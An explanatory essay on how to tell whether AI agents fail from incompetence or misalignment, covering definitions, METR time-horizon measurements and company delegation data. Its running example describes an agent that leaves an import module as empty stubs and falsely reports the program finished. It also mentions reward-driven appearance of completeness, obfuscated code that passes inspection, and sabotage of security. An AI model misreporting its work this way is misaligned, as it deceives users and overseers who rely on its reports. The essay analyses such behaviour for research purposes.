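# Why capable AI systems keep failing from incompetence as people give them harder tasks

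## What does it mean to blame an AI's failure on incompetence?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. It works in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the software around it carries the action out and adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next action. Agents fail at some of the programming, research and office work people give them. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability to do the task, or because training has left it aiming at something other than what its user asked for. Researchers call the study of this second problem AI alignment.

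Suppose a small firm asks an agent to build an inventory program with three parts: a database, a web page for the warehouse staff, and a module that imports ten years of old records. The job would take a skilled programmer about two days. The agent works through the afternoon and reports that the program is finished. The database and web page work, but the import module consists of empty functions with sensible names.

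The agent may have lost track of the import module. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and by the end of the afternoon the notes about the module may have dropped out of it or been buried under hours of later output. The agent then wrote its report from the plan, which listed the module as a step, and nothing checked the plan against the code. Or perhaps, during training, graders who could not check everything gave high scores to work that looked complete, so the model learned to produce such work. The import module was the hardest part to test, so leaving it empty carried the least risk of a bad score. The firm sees the same files and the same message in either case. Real cases look much like this one, and Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* concedes that ability and alignment are hard to tell apart in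 many of its own examples.

If the agent lost track, this was a *competence failure*, in which a system aims at what the user asked but fails because it can't do the task. This includes failures from unreliable ability, so an agent that completes nine such projects and drops a module in the tenth still has a competence failure. If the agent was aiming at a report that would pass, this was an *alignment failure*, which happens because the system is aiming at something other than what the user asked. "Aiming" here is shorthand for the kind of result that training has disposed a system to bring about, and implies nothing about consciousness.

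*Attribution* means deciding which cause, or mix of causes, explains a failure. The *incompetence excuse* is an attribution used as a defence, in which someone claims that a given failure was a competence failure and so is not evidence of misalignment. In a broader form of the excuse, people say they don't worry about AI risk because AI systems are so bad at things. A newsletter essay, *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, replies that some kinds of incompetence are a reason to worry more. In the stock-keeping case, the empty module and the false report are separate failures and could have different causes. The agent may have been too weak to write a working import module, and may also have learned to cover up gaps of that kind.

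What the firm should do next depends on why the agent failed. If the agent lost track, the firm can split the project into smaller jobs, add a step that compares the code with the plan, or wait for a better model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) names more capable AI as a major remedy for mistakes, along with automatic checks on each action, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes. For misalignment, it instead recommends better oversight of the behaviour that training rewards and, in case that fails, monitoring and access limits like those a company would use against an insider it does not trust.

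The cause also affects what a stronger model would do. If it had the right aim, it would write the import module, but if it aimed only to look finished, it might write a module that handles the firm's sample file and corrupts everything else, then report on it more persuasively. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early code-writing model Codex, warns that a very capable model trained on user approval might produce obfuscated code that looks good even on careful inspection. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives the slow sabotage of computer security as an example of the subtler damage that also becomes possible. More immediately, the firm can take the agent's account of the database and the web page more or less at face value after an honest slip, but has to check both again after an alignment failure.

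### Where to draw the line

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), distinguishes incompetence from misalignment by what the AI is trying to do. An AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares A to a human assistant who is doing their best. That assistant may misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or misjudge what H wants, and still be aligned. More knowledge or skill would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Because alignment depends on what A thinks H wants, an A that buys apples in the mistaken belief that H prefers them to oranges has made an error but remains aligned. Such errors can be grave, and Christiano says an aligned assistant might even build an unaligned AI by accident. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment" and described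 a system as misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want.

This definition gives a clear answer about the stock-keeping program only to someone who already knows what the agent was trying to do. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what would count as a motive in an AI system. He warns against inferring the motive from the training objective, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. He also says alignment is hard to talk about for very weak systems, because an assistant that cannot recognise or communicate with H may be neither aligned nor misaligned in any useful sense. This point still matters to people who build tests. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), which measures whether agents work out a project's true requirements, treats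 the near-zero scores of small models as a measure of missing ability.

The Codex paper classifies failures by ability, which an experimenter can test, rather than by motive. A system that fails at something it cannot do is, in the paper's words, "not misaligned; it is just incompetent". Under the definition in an appendix, a model that outputs B when the user would prefer A is misaligned if it was "capable of outputting A instead" and was also capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B. A model counts as having an ability if researchers can bring it out with a different prompt or a little extra training, or if the model can do some other task that requires it.

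In the paper's test, researchers put three solved problems in front of a new programming problem. In one version the solutions are correct, and in the other each contains a subtle bug. A model that writes cleaner code after the correct examples evidently can write cleaner code, so extra bugs after the faulty examples point to misalignment. The second part of the condition has weaker support, because the paper assumes that the model could easily learn to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

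In the stock-keeping case, the diagnosis depends largely on what A is. If A is the finished program, the agent may well have been incapable of writing it, and the empty module is a competence failure. If A is a truthful message that the import module is still empty, the agent needs much less ability, and the firm can test for it by opening a fresh session and asking the agent to list what is missing. If the agent can do this and can tell that its user wants a true report, it counts as misaligned for having sent a false one.

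That verdict might still be wrong, because an unfamiliar input can make a model unable to do in one setting what it does easily in another. The Codex paper raises this possibility but describes it as unlikely for its own prompts, because the planted bugs resembled errors common in the public code that Codex had learned from. An agent several hours into a project is in a more unusual situation, and its success in a fresh session does not prove that it had the same ability at the end of a long one. Read strictly, the condition is also met by a system that usually produces A and fails once, so it works better when applied to failure rates over many attempts than to a single episode.

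Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A misaligned system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers", while in a mistake "the AI system did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences". They define "know" broadly. A system knows about a reason for its output if that reason is present in the system or in its training, even if the system cannot put it into words. It would be enough if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect the reason. Reasons present only in the outside world do not count. For example, if a joke about death misfires because the user is at a funeral, and nobody had told the system about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

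By this standard, the false report is misalignment if a probe could have found "the import module is empty" in the model's activations as it wrote the message, whether or not the model had anything like a plan to deceive. If the firm had mentioned the module only in a phone call, leaving it out would be a mistake rather than misalignment. This category of misalignment is wider than Christiano's in at least one respect, because Shah and colleagues include a lending system that has picked up a bias against minority applicants, and a system could have such a bias while trying its best. They also require a mistake to involve a fairly short sequence of outputs, to separate mistakes from harms that build up slowly across society. An afternoon of programming is presumably short enough, though months of work by hundreds of agents might not be.

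The definitions also disagree about whose wishes matter. Christiano uses the operator's, the Codex paper uses the user's, and Shah and colleagues use the developer's. For the stock-keeping firm, these wishes are all the same. They differ when, say, a user asks for malware and the developer wants the system to refuse.

Researchers who need to classify many failures often give the job to another language model. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, uses a judge model that classifies malformed tool calls as tool-use failures and the knowing submission of bad output as an alignment failure. *ConflictBench* (2026), which puts AI systems into conflicts between human welfare and other goals, uses a judge that reads an agent's written reasoning and actions, then attributes each failed episode to insufficient capability or misaligned values.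 That judge is also instructed to find misalignment whenever the agent's final action directly causes the bad outcome, so a well-meant mistake at the last step is misclassified. Any judge of this kind is limited by how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what produced the action. A bad early decision may also show its effects only many steps later, so *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, includes in the diagnosis of a failure the point at which it became inevitable.

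### Long tasks and time horizons

That delay is characteristic of a *long-horizon agent*, an AI system that takes many actions with tools before anyone checks its work. Its later actions build on the results of earlier ones. The warehouse web page reads from the database, so a poor choice of table format in the first half hour affects nearly everything the agent writes afterwards. By contrast, a person who asks a chatbot a single question can look at the answer before relying on it. The amount of human supervision varies, and Redwood Research describes a spectrum from an interactive session with a person present, through a single agent working alone on a moderately large task, to a planner agent that launches and directs many others.

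To compare systems on such work, researchers use the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They estimate how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, have the AI system attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Because the unit is human working time, a system with a two-day horizon may itself run for only an hour. A two-day horizon also doesn't mean that the system can be trusted with two-day projects, since it would fail about half of those in the collection. The horizon at 80% success is shorter. A failed attempt lowers the figure whatever its cause, so a time horizon alone cannot distinguish competence failures from alignment failures.

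Longer time horizons seem to make incompetence a weaker excuse for failure. Let *c* be the share of tasks that a system fails for lack of competence and *a* the share that it fails through misalignment, leaving mixed cases aside. The probability that incompetence explains a given failure is then *c*/(*c* + *a*). Suppose a weak system fails 40 tasks in 100 for lack of competence and 2 through misalignment. Incompetence explains about 95% of its failures. If its skills improve until *c* is 3 in 100 while *a* stays at 2, incompetence explains only 60%. There are reasons to expect *c* to fall faster than *a*. Greater capability directly reduces mistakes, as Shah and colleagues point out, but it does not by itself correct a wrong aim, and the Codex paper expects misalignment to get worse as capabilities grow. It is also hard to believe that a system was unable to write a program when it has already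 written harder ones. On this view, people who keep excusing failures as systems improve are overlooking a growing share of the evidence for misalignment.

As AI becomes more capable, people entrust it with "more general and consequential tasks", as *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) puts it, and *c* need not fall when the work is harder.

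## Why would failures persist if the systems keep improving?

The argument that failures will persist has two premises:

1. A system's chance of success depends on *relative difficulty*, which is how hard a task is compared with what the system can usually do.
2. When a system improves, people give it harder tasks.

Systems will therefore keep failing at the *delegation frontier*, the hardest, longest or least familiar tasks that people currently give them, even as failures on any fixed task become rarer. At the firm with the inventory program, for example, a newer agent might write the import module without trouble. That success might lead the firm to ask for a program that also predicts demand and orders stock from suppliers, and the agent might get that wrong. To the warehouse staff, AI would seem to have hardly improved.

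Statisticians assume the first premise when they score AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give each system an ability and each task a difficulty, and make the odds of success depend on the gap between the two. An experiment also supports the claim about fixed tasks. When Hägele and colleagues gave the same questions to Qwen3 models of increasing size, the larger models did better, with the fastest improvement on the hardest questions.

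The second premise needs to be stronger. The conclusion follows only if people raise the difficulty of what they delegate about as fast as the systems improve. If the firm's requests get only slightly harder each year while the agents get much better, failures at the frontier will become rare too.

### Harder, longer and less familiar

A task can be beyond a system in three ways. It may be harder, because one step needs an idea or skill the system lacks. It may be longer, with many steps that the system can do individually but that depend on earlier ones. Or it may be less familiar, because the system's training included little work of that kind. For the inventory program, finding the cheapest delivery schedule for forty warehouses would be harder, adding thirty ordinary modules would be longer, and reading a record format that one defunct supplier invented would be less familiar.

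Most of the measurements concern task length. The best known are the time horizons that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates from software tasks. According to the FAQ for its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, since a thousand people could share them out. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Earlier agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

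METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which works fairly well over a wide range of tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows only that a job takes two hours therefore can't reliably predict whether GPT-5 can do it.

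AI systems may be unable to do unfamiliar tasks, even short ones. Because METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurements to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The recent speed-up in AI progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a computer can check the answers.

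METR included some tasks that are harder to check in a November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement, and it is hard to say whether the models lacked the ability or had little training in such work. A firm that moves its agent from writing software to choosing suppliers may greatly raise the relative difficulty of the work without making the job longer.

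### A model with two quantities

The effect of moving the frontier is easiest to see with length alone. Let *t* be the length of a task in skilled-human working time and *h* the system's 50% time horizon, and suppose that

success = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*).

This formula is an illustration, not a measured law. It gives 50% when the task is exactly as long as the horizon, and it depends only on the ratio *t*/*h*, which is the simplest form of the first premise. It is a special case of the curve METR fits to its data. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of task length, and estimates the slope. The formula fixes the slope so that the odds of success are *h*/*t*, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds. An 80% chance of success then requires a task a quarter as long as the horizon.

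Suppose the firm's agent has a horizon of four working days. The inventory program takes a skilled programmer two days, so *t*/*h* is 1/2 and the agent succeeds 67% of the time. Then a new model comes out with a horizon eight times as long.

| Horizon | Length of the task | *t*/*h* | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 2 days | 1/2 | 67% |
| 32 days | 2 days (unchanged) | 1/16 | 94% |
| 32 days | 8 days (fourfold) | 1/4 | 80% |
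| 32 days | 16 days (eightfold) | 1/2 | 67% |
| 32 days | 32 days (sixteenfold) | 1 | 50% |

If the firm keeps ordering two-day programs, the failure rate falls from one in three to about one in seventeen. If it orders programs eight times as long, the better model fails as often as the old one did on two-day programs, though each success is worth far more. If it orders programs sixteen times as long, the better model fails more often than the old one did.

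Most firms will give AI agents a mix of routine and frontier tasks. If 900 of a firm's 1,000 tasks are routine and fail 1% of the time, and the other 100 are frontier tasks that fail a third of the time, the routine tasks produce 9 failures and the frontier tasks about 33. Roughly 79% of the failures then come from a tenth of the tasks, while the overall failure rate is only about 4%. Automating more routine work could lower that rate further without making the agent any more reliable on frontier tasks.

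Incompetence becomes a weaker excuse for failures as models improve at a fixed task, but it can remain a strong one if people give them harder tasks. If the failures in the table are competence failures and misalignment adds 2 failures in every 100 tasks, as in the earlier example where incompetence explained 95% of a weak system's failures, then incompetence explains about 94% of the old model's failures on the two-day program. For the new model on the same program, the share drops to about 75%, and it would keep dropping with each later model. But on the sixteen-day program, incompetence again explains 94% of the new model's failures.

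The calculation assumes that misalignment stays at 2 in 100 however hard the work becomes. This favors the excuse that the work was too hard, because several experiments have found more cheating on harder tasks. Difficulty also can't explain the 9 failures on routine work, though they may still be honest mistakes.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's measurements suggest that an eightfold increase in *h* takes about a year. Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 4 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from the spring of 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least 240 times GPT-4's figure from about three years earlier.

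The rate of growth depends on the period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up from 2024. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, describes growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America's report on the November update gives a doubling time of four months, which amounts to eightfold growth in a year.

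The trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when the calculation accounted for people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two skilled people would more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

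METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than most of the tasks, which leaves little data for fitting the curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that rapid progress made new ones necessary.

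METR responded by making the tasks harder. The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. METR did this to measure capability, whereas a firm would do it to get more work done. METR's experience is still a small example of both halves of the argument, because failures on the old tasks became too rare to measure and the testers had to set harder tasks to find informative failures again.

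### Older versions of the idea

Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how organisations such as hospitals and airlines keep working under strain, describe a similar pattern called the *law of stretched systems*. The law holds that people use any improvement in a system to demand more of it, until it again runs close to its limit. A hospital that buys a faster scanner, for instance, tends to book more patients and ends up with no more slack than before. In Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, David Woods, a leading figure in the field, warns that the adaptations that keep a system going can make it brittle later if nobody manages them.

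The comparison breaks down because the hospital does more of the same scans, whereas agents are given harder tasks. A firm that has its agent write forty two-day programs instead of one has stretched the agent in Woods's sense, but *t*/*h* is the same for every program, and so is the expected failure rate. People also respond to strain in a way that agents may not. Kitchen Soap's *Stress, Strain, and Reminders* (2015) describes how Woods and a colleague, Wreathall, compare a team to a piece of metal under load. Up to a point the team stretches evenly, but beyond that "competence envelope" its members have to reorganise, improvise and make trade-offs. A team in that position usually knows that something is wrong and can tell a manager, whereas the agent with the empty import module reported that it had finished.

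The *Peltzman effect* is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers respond to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancels some or all of the benefit. People who give better AI systems harder tasks also use part of an improvement for something other than safety. But Peltzman's drivers took new risks on journeys they already made, and his argument was about total deaths. Failures on harder tasks can persist while total failures fall, as they would for a firm whose routine work became nearly perfect. Asking for a harder program also need not be reckless, since a firm that checks the result before using it may lose only an afternoon's work at worst.

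### Could the systems overtake the work?

The formula suggests why people might keep pace with improving systems without intending to. If a user tolerates a failure rate of *f*, the longest task they will delegate is *h* × *f*/(1 − *f*). Someone who accepts failure a third of the time will delegate tasks up to half the horizon, and someone who accepts only 5% will delegate tasks up to about a nineteenth of it. If the horizon grows eightfold and the user's tolerance stays the same, the longest task they will delegate also becomes eight times as long.

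Tolerance for failure may fall, however. Hägele and colleagues point out that the risks from failure become more severe as tasks widen in scope, and a firm that tolerates a faulty inventory program may be much stricter about one that spends its money. A stricter user still has a frontier, but fewer tasks fail there. Cost also limits delegation. METR has compared what people and AI agents spend to get the same improvement in a contest to train a small language model quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models became more expensive than people at budgets somewhere between $0 and $3,300, and that agents generally fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. A firm that watches its spending would stop delegating at around the point where agents become more expensive than people, even if it tolerated their failures.

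A more basic objection is that demand for harder tasks may run out. The firm has one warehouse, and once its software works it may want nothing more ambitious. Even large projects are finite. A program that would take one person two years is about 4,000 hours of work, which is 250 times a 16-hour horizon on METR's scale. Nobody knows whether the horizon will keep doubling every four months, but if it did, it would reach that length in under three years, and four more doublings would cut the failure rate on the project to about 6%.

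The objection is correct for users who do reach such a ceiling, and their agents' remaining failures become steadily harder to excuse. But it is less convincing for users as a whole. Users are most likely to run out of harder work when "harder" means longer, because a firm has only so many projects that it cannot split into parts. Research, by contrast, has no obvious last problem. Firms may also have divided work into small jobs to suit human employees, and could recombine them, for example by having the agent that wrote the inventory program also run the purchasing. And a system starts with a shorter horizon each time it moves into an unfamiliar line of work.

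Capability might also grow faster than the difficulty of the tasks people assign, even while they have harder ones to give, because people are slow to hand them over. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that the record set by Claude Mythos Preview will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over more control. Suppose a firm waits for a year of good results each time before doubling the length of its tasks, while the horizon grows eightfold a year. Starting from *t*/*h* = 1/2, its agents would fail only about 3% of the time after two years. Systems could also start improving faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November that concluded AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the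 help of AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

Developers are trying to shorten the delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, says users can delegate "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". This is advertising and doesn't show that any users have done so.

The better reply is that people's tasks have to outpace AI's time horizon on their own work, which may be far shorter than the horizon METR measured. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a computer, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Citing METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that few of the tasks penalize a mistake and none involve dealing with other agents. METR's follow-up research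 found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with horizons of very different lengths, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that almost nothing about real work can be learned from the measurements.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that the length of task AI completes with 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that is typical, a cautious firm could keep pace with its agents fairly easily, but it could give them tasks that are too long if it relied on the METR-based estimates.

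Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. It covers only two AI companies, Google's data come from a single period, and Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. The figures also depend on which tasks employees chose to delegate. If they gave the model short but unusually difficult jobs, the horizon would look short however capable the model was. Neither the benchmark nor the company data can show on its own whether people's demands are keeping up with the models' abilities. That would require records of what people delegate as the models change.

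## Do people really hand over harder work as AI improves?

Most records of what people delegate to AI agents belong to the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic has published three studies of Claude Code, its programming agent, and OpenAI has published two reports on its own researchers. These records give good evidence that people hand over harder work than they used to, weaker evidence that the work is longer, and very little evidence that it is less familiar to the agents. They also suggest that the systems have improved faster than the typical task has become harder.

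Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions, including those of outside customers, to measure how long agents work without a person stepping in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how its research staff used agents from January to August. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November.

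| Study | Period | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own staff | February to August 2025 | Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 to 3.8 |
| | | Longest run of tool calls without human input | 9.8 to 21.2 |
| | | Human messages per transcript | 6.2 to 4.1 |
| Anthropic, Claude Code users | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 | 99.9th percentile of working time before the agent stops | Under 25 to over 45 minutes |
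| Anthropic, Claude Code users | October 2025 to April 2026 | Estimated market price of the average session's work | Up 27% |
| OpenAI, own researchers | March to October 2026 | Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% to 46% |
| | | Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% to 35% |

A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or running a command. None of the measures captures relative difficulty directly. The first five describe the work but not the agent's ability, and the last two describe the agent's results on work that may have changed.

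### Harder tasks

Anthropic's staff study rated task complexity from 1, a basic edit, to 5, work that would take an expert weeks or months. Tasks averaging 3.2 included finding out why a Python program could not load a module. Tasks averaging 3.8 included building and tuning a caching system, which stores results so a program doesn't have to recompute them. Work on new features rose from 14% to 37% of the transcripts, and design or planning rose from 1% to 10%.

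These are shares of a sample, so they don't show how much work of each kind people delegated. Staff may have handed over as many simple repairs in August as in February and added harder jobs, which would still move the delegation frontier.

In the interviews, many employees said they started with simple requests and moved on to more complex ones as their trust grew. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for the last mile of a known one, and eventually for the daily commute. Most kept design decisions for themselves, but many called this boundary a "moving target" that they reconsidered as the models improved. This is close to what the second premise predicts. However, the interviewees work for the developer, Anthropic, and answered under their own names. Anthropic also warns that enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

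The larger study of Claude Code users shows a similar trend outside the company. Anthropic had a model estimate what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, calibrated against real job postings. The average estimate rose by 27%. It rose by about 43% for building new software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so a shift towards more expensive kinds of work can't explain all of the rise. But price combines two of the three forms of difficulty, because a job costs more if it takes longer or needs a rarer skill. Anthropic calls the estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

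Another problem is that AI models did much of the rating in these studies by reading transcripts. A newer agent may respond to the same request with more planning, more tests and a longer explanation, and a rater could mistake this for a more complex task. Anthropic compared its labels with automatic records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier labelled as writing or changing code. This supports the labels for kinds of work, but is little evidence that the difficulty scores are accurate.

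### Longer tasks

Longer runs of tool calls with fewer human messages suggest that people are handing over bigger pieces of work. The change in the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, also suggests this. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

But turn length measures machine time, while the time horizon measures human working time. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and an agent that gets stuck can take a long turn on a short task. Anthropic also found that turn length increased smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each model release if capability alone were responsible. The company suggests that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed.

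After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in more people with little experience of the agent. Anthropic also suspects that people returning from holiday replaced open-ended hobby projects with narrower work tasks. If so, part of the earlier rise may have been seasonal. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, describes the longest turns rebounding when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which would mean that capability affects turn length more than the smooth part of the curve suggests.

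In its first report, OpenAI says that its researchers increasingly delegate "higher level and longer-horizon tasks". The accompanying chart supports this only indirectly, because it divides the agents' output by kind of research work, not by task length. Much of the growth in use comes from running more agents at once. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays, and that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents simultaneously. Researchers can delegate far more work this way without making any single task longer.

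### Less familiar tasks

People use agents for work that is unfamiliar to themselves, but the argument about failure requires work that is unfamiliar to the *agent*. Anthropic's employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, and the interviews include examples of server and database engineers building user interfaces. A model has probably seen many user interfaces in training, however new they are to the person asking for one. One employee said they used Claude where they had little background themselves but expected the overall complexity to be low, which is almost the opposite of the delegation frontier.

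The user's inexperience can still make failure more likely. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task were verified successes 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for intermediate or more advanced users. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences. A user who knows the subject can describe the task more precisely and notice a bad answer. One Anthropic security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way" that a less experienced person might have accepted.

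People are giving AI some new kinds of work. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions, and the fastest-growing groups of users outside software were in management, sales and law. But software engineering accounted for nearly half of 998,481 sampled tool calls made by customers through Anthropic's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this concentration. The tool-call figures date from early 2026 and count individual actions, which gives extra weight to programming jobs with many small edits. They don't show whether people are choosing less familiar problems within each field.

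### How much people hold back

Most use is far from the frontier. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Anthropic found that almost every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. In the staff survey, respondents reported using Claude in about 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. That figure is low partly because some respondents took "fully delegate" to mean work that needed no checking, while others allowed for light oversight.

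Staff also chose tasks they expected Claude to do well. They favoured work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of a project or unlikely to cause harm if it went wrong. One employee sent throwaway research code straight to Claude but kept conceptually difficult problems for themselves. This selection lowers the failure rate in usage records, and the rate can fall further as people learn which tasks not to hand over, even if the model stays the same. For example, a firm that has seen one import module go missing may write the next one itself.

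Anthropic uses the term *deployment overhang* for the gap between what models can handle and what people let them do. As part of its evidence, it reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest class of tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also compares Claude Code's longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans nearly five hours. It acknowledges that the two figures measure different things and that METR's tests involve no real consequences.

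Caution may explain much of this difference. In the illustrative model from the previous section, someone who accepts only a 5% failure rate should give an AI system with a five-hour horizon tasks of no more than about 16 minutes, so a person who gives it short tasks may be using it sensibly. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies earn money when people delegate more.

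The stronger form of the second premise, that difficulty keeps pace with ability, looks doubtful for typical tasks. If price is proportional to length, the average Claude Code task became 27% longer in the six months from October to April. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in that time. If the average task was half as long as the horizon in October, it would be a little over a fifth as long in April, and the failure rate in the illustrative model would fall from 33% to 18%. Success rates did rise over the period in sessions that produced code, both for people in software jobs and for everyone else.

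The extreme tasks may be different. An increase from 25 to 45 minutes in a little over three months is about as fast as a horizon that doubles every four months. The match is only suggestive, because it compares machine time with human time over a single favourable period. But it fits the idea that a small share of ambitious work gets harder as fast as the models improve, while most work gets harder more slowly. The overall failure rate could then fall without changing much on the hardest tasks.

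### Supervision and agents that ask

People also change how they supervise. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

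People seem to supervise AI less on harder tasks. Among tool calls made through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% had some form of human involvement on the simplest tasks, compared with only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps. Anthropic says its classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

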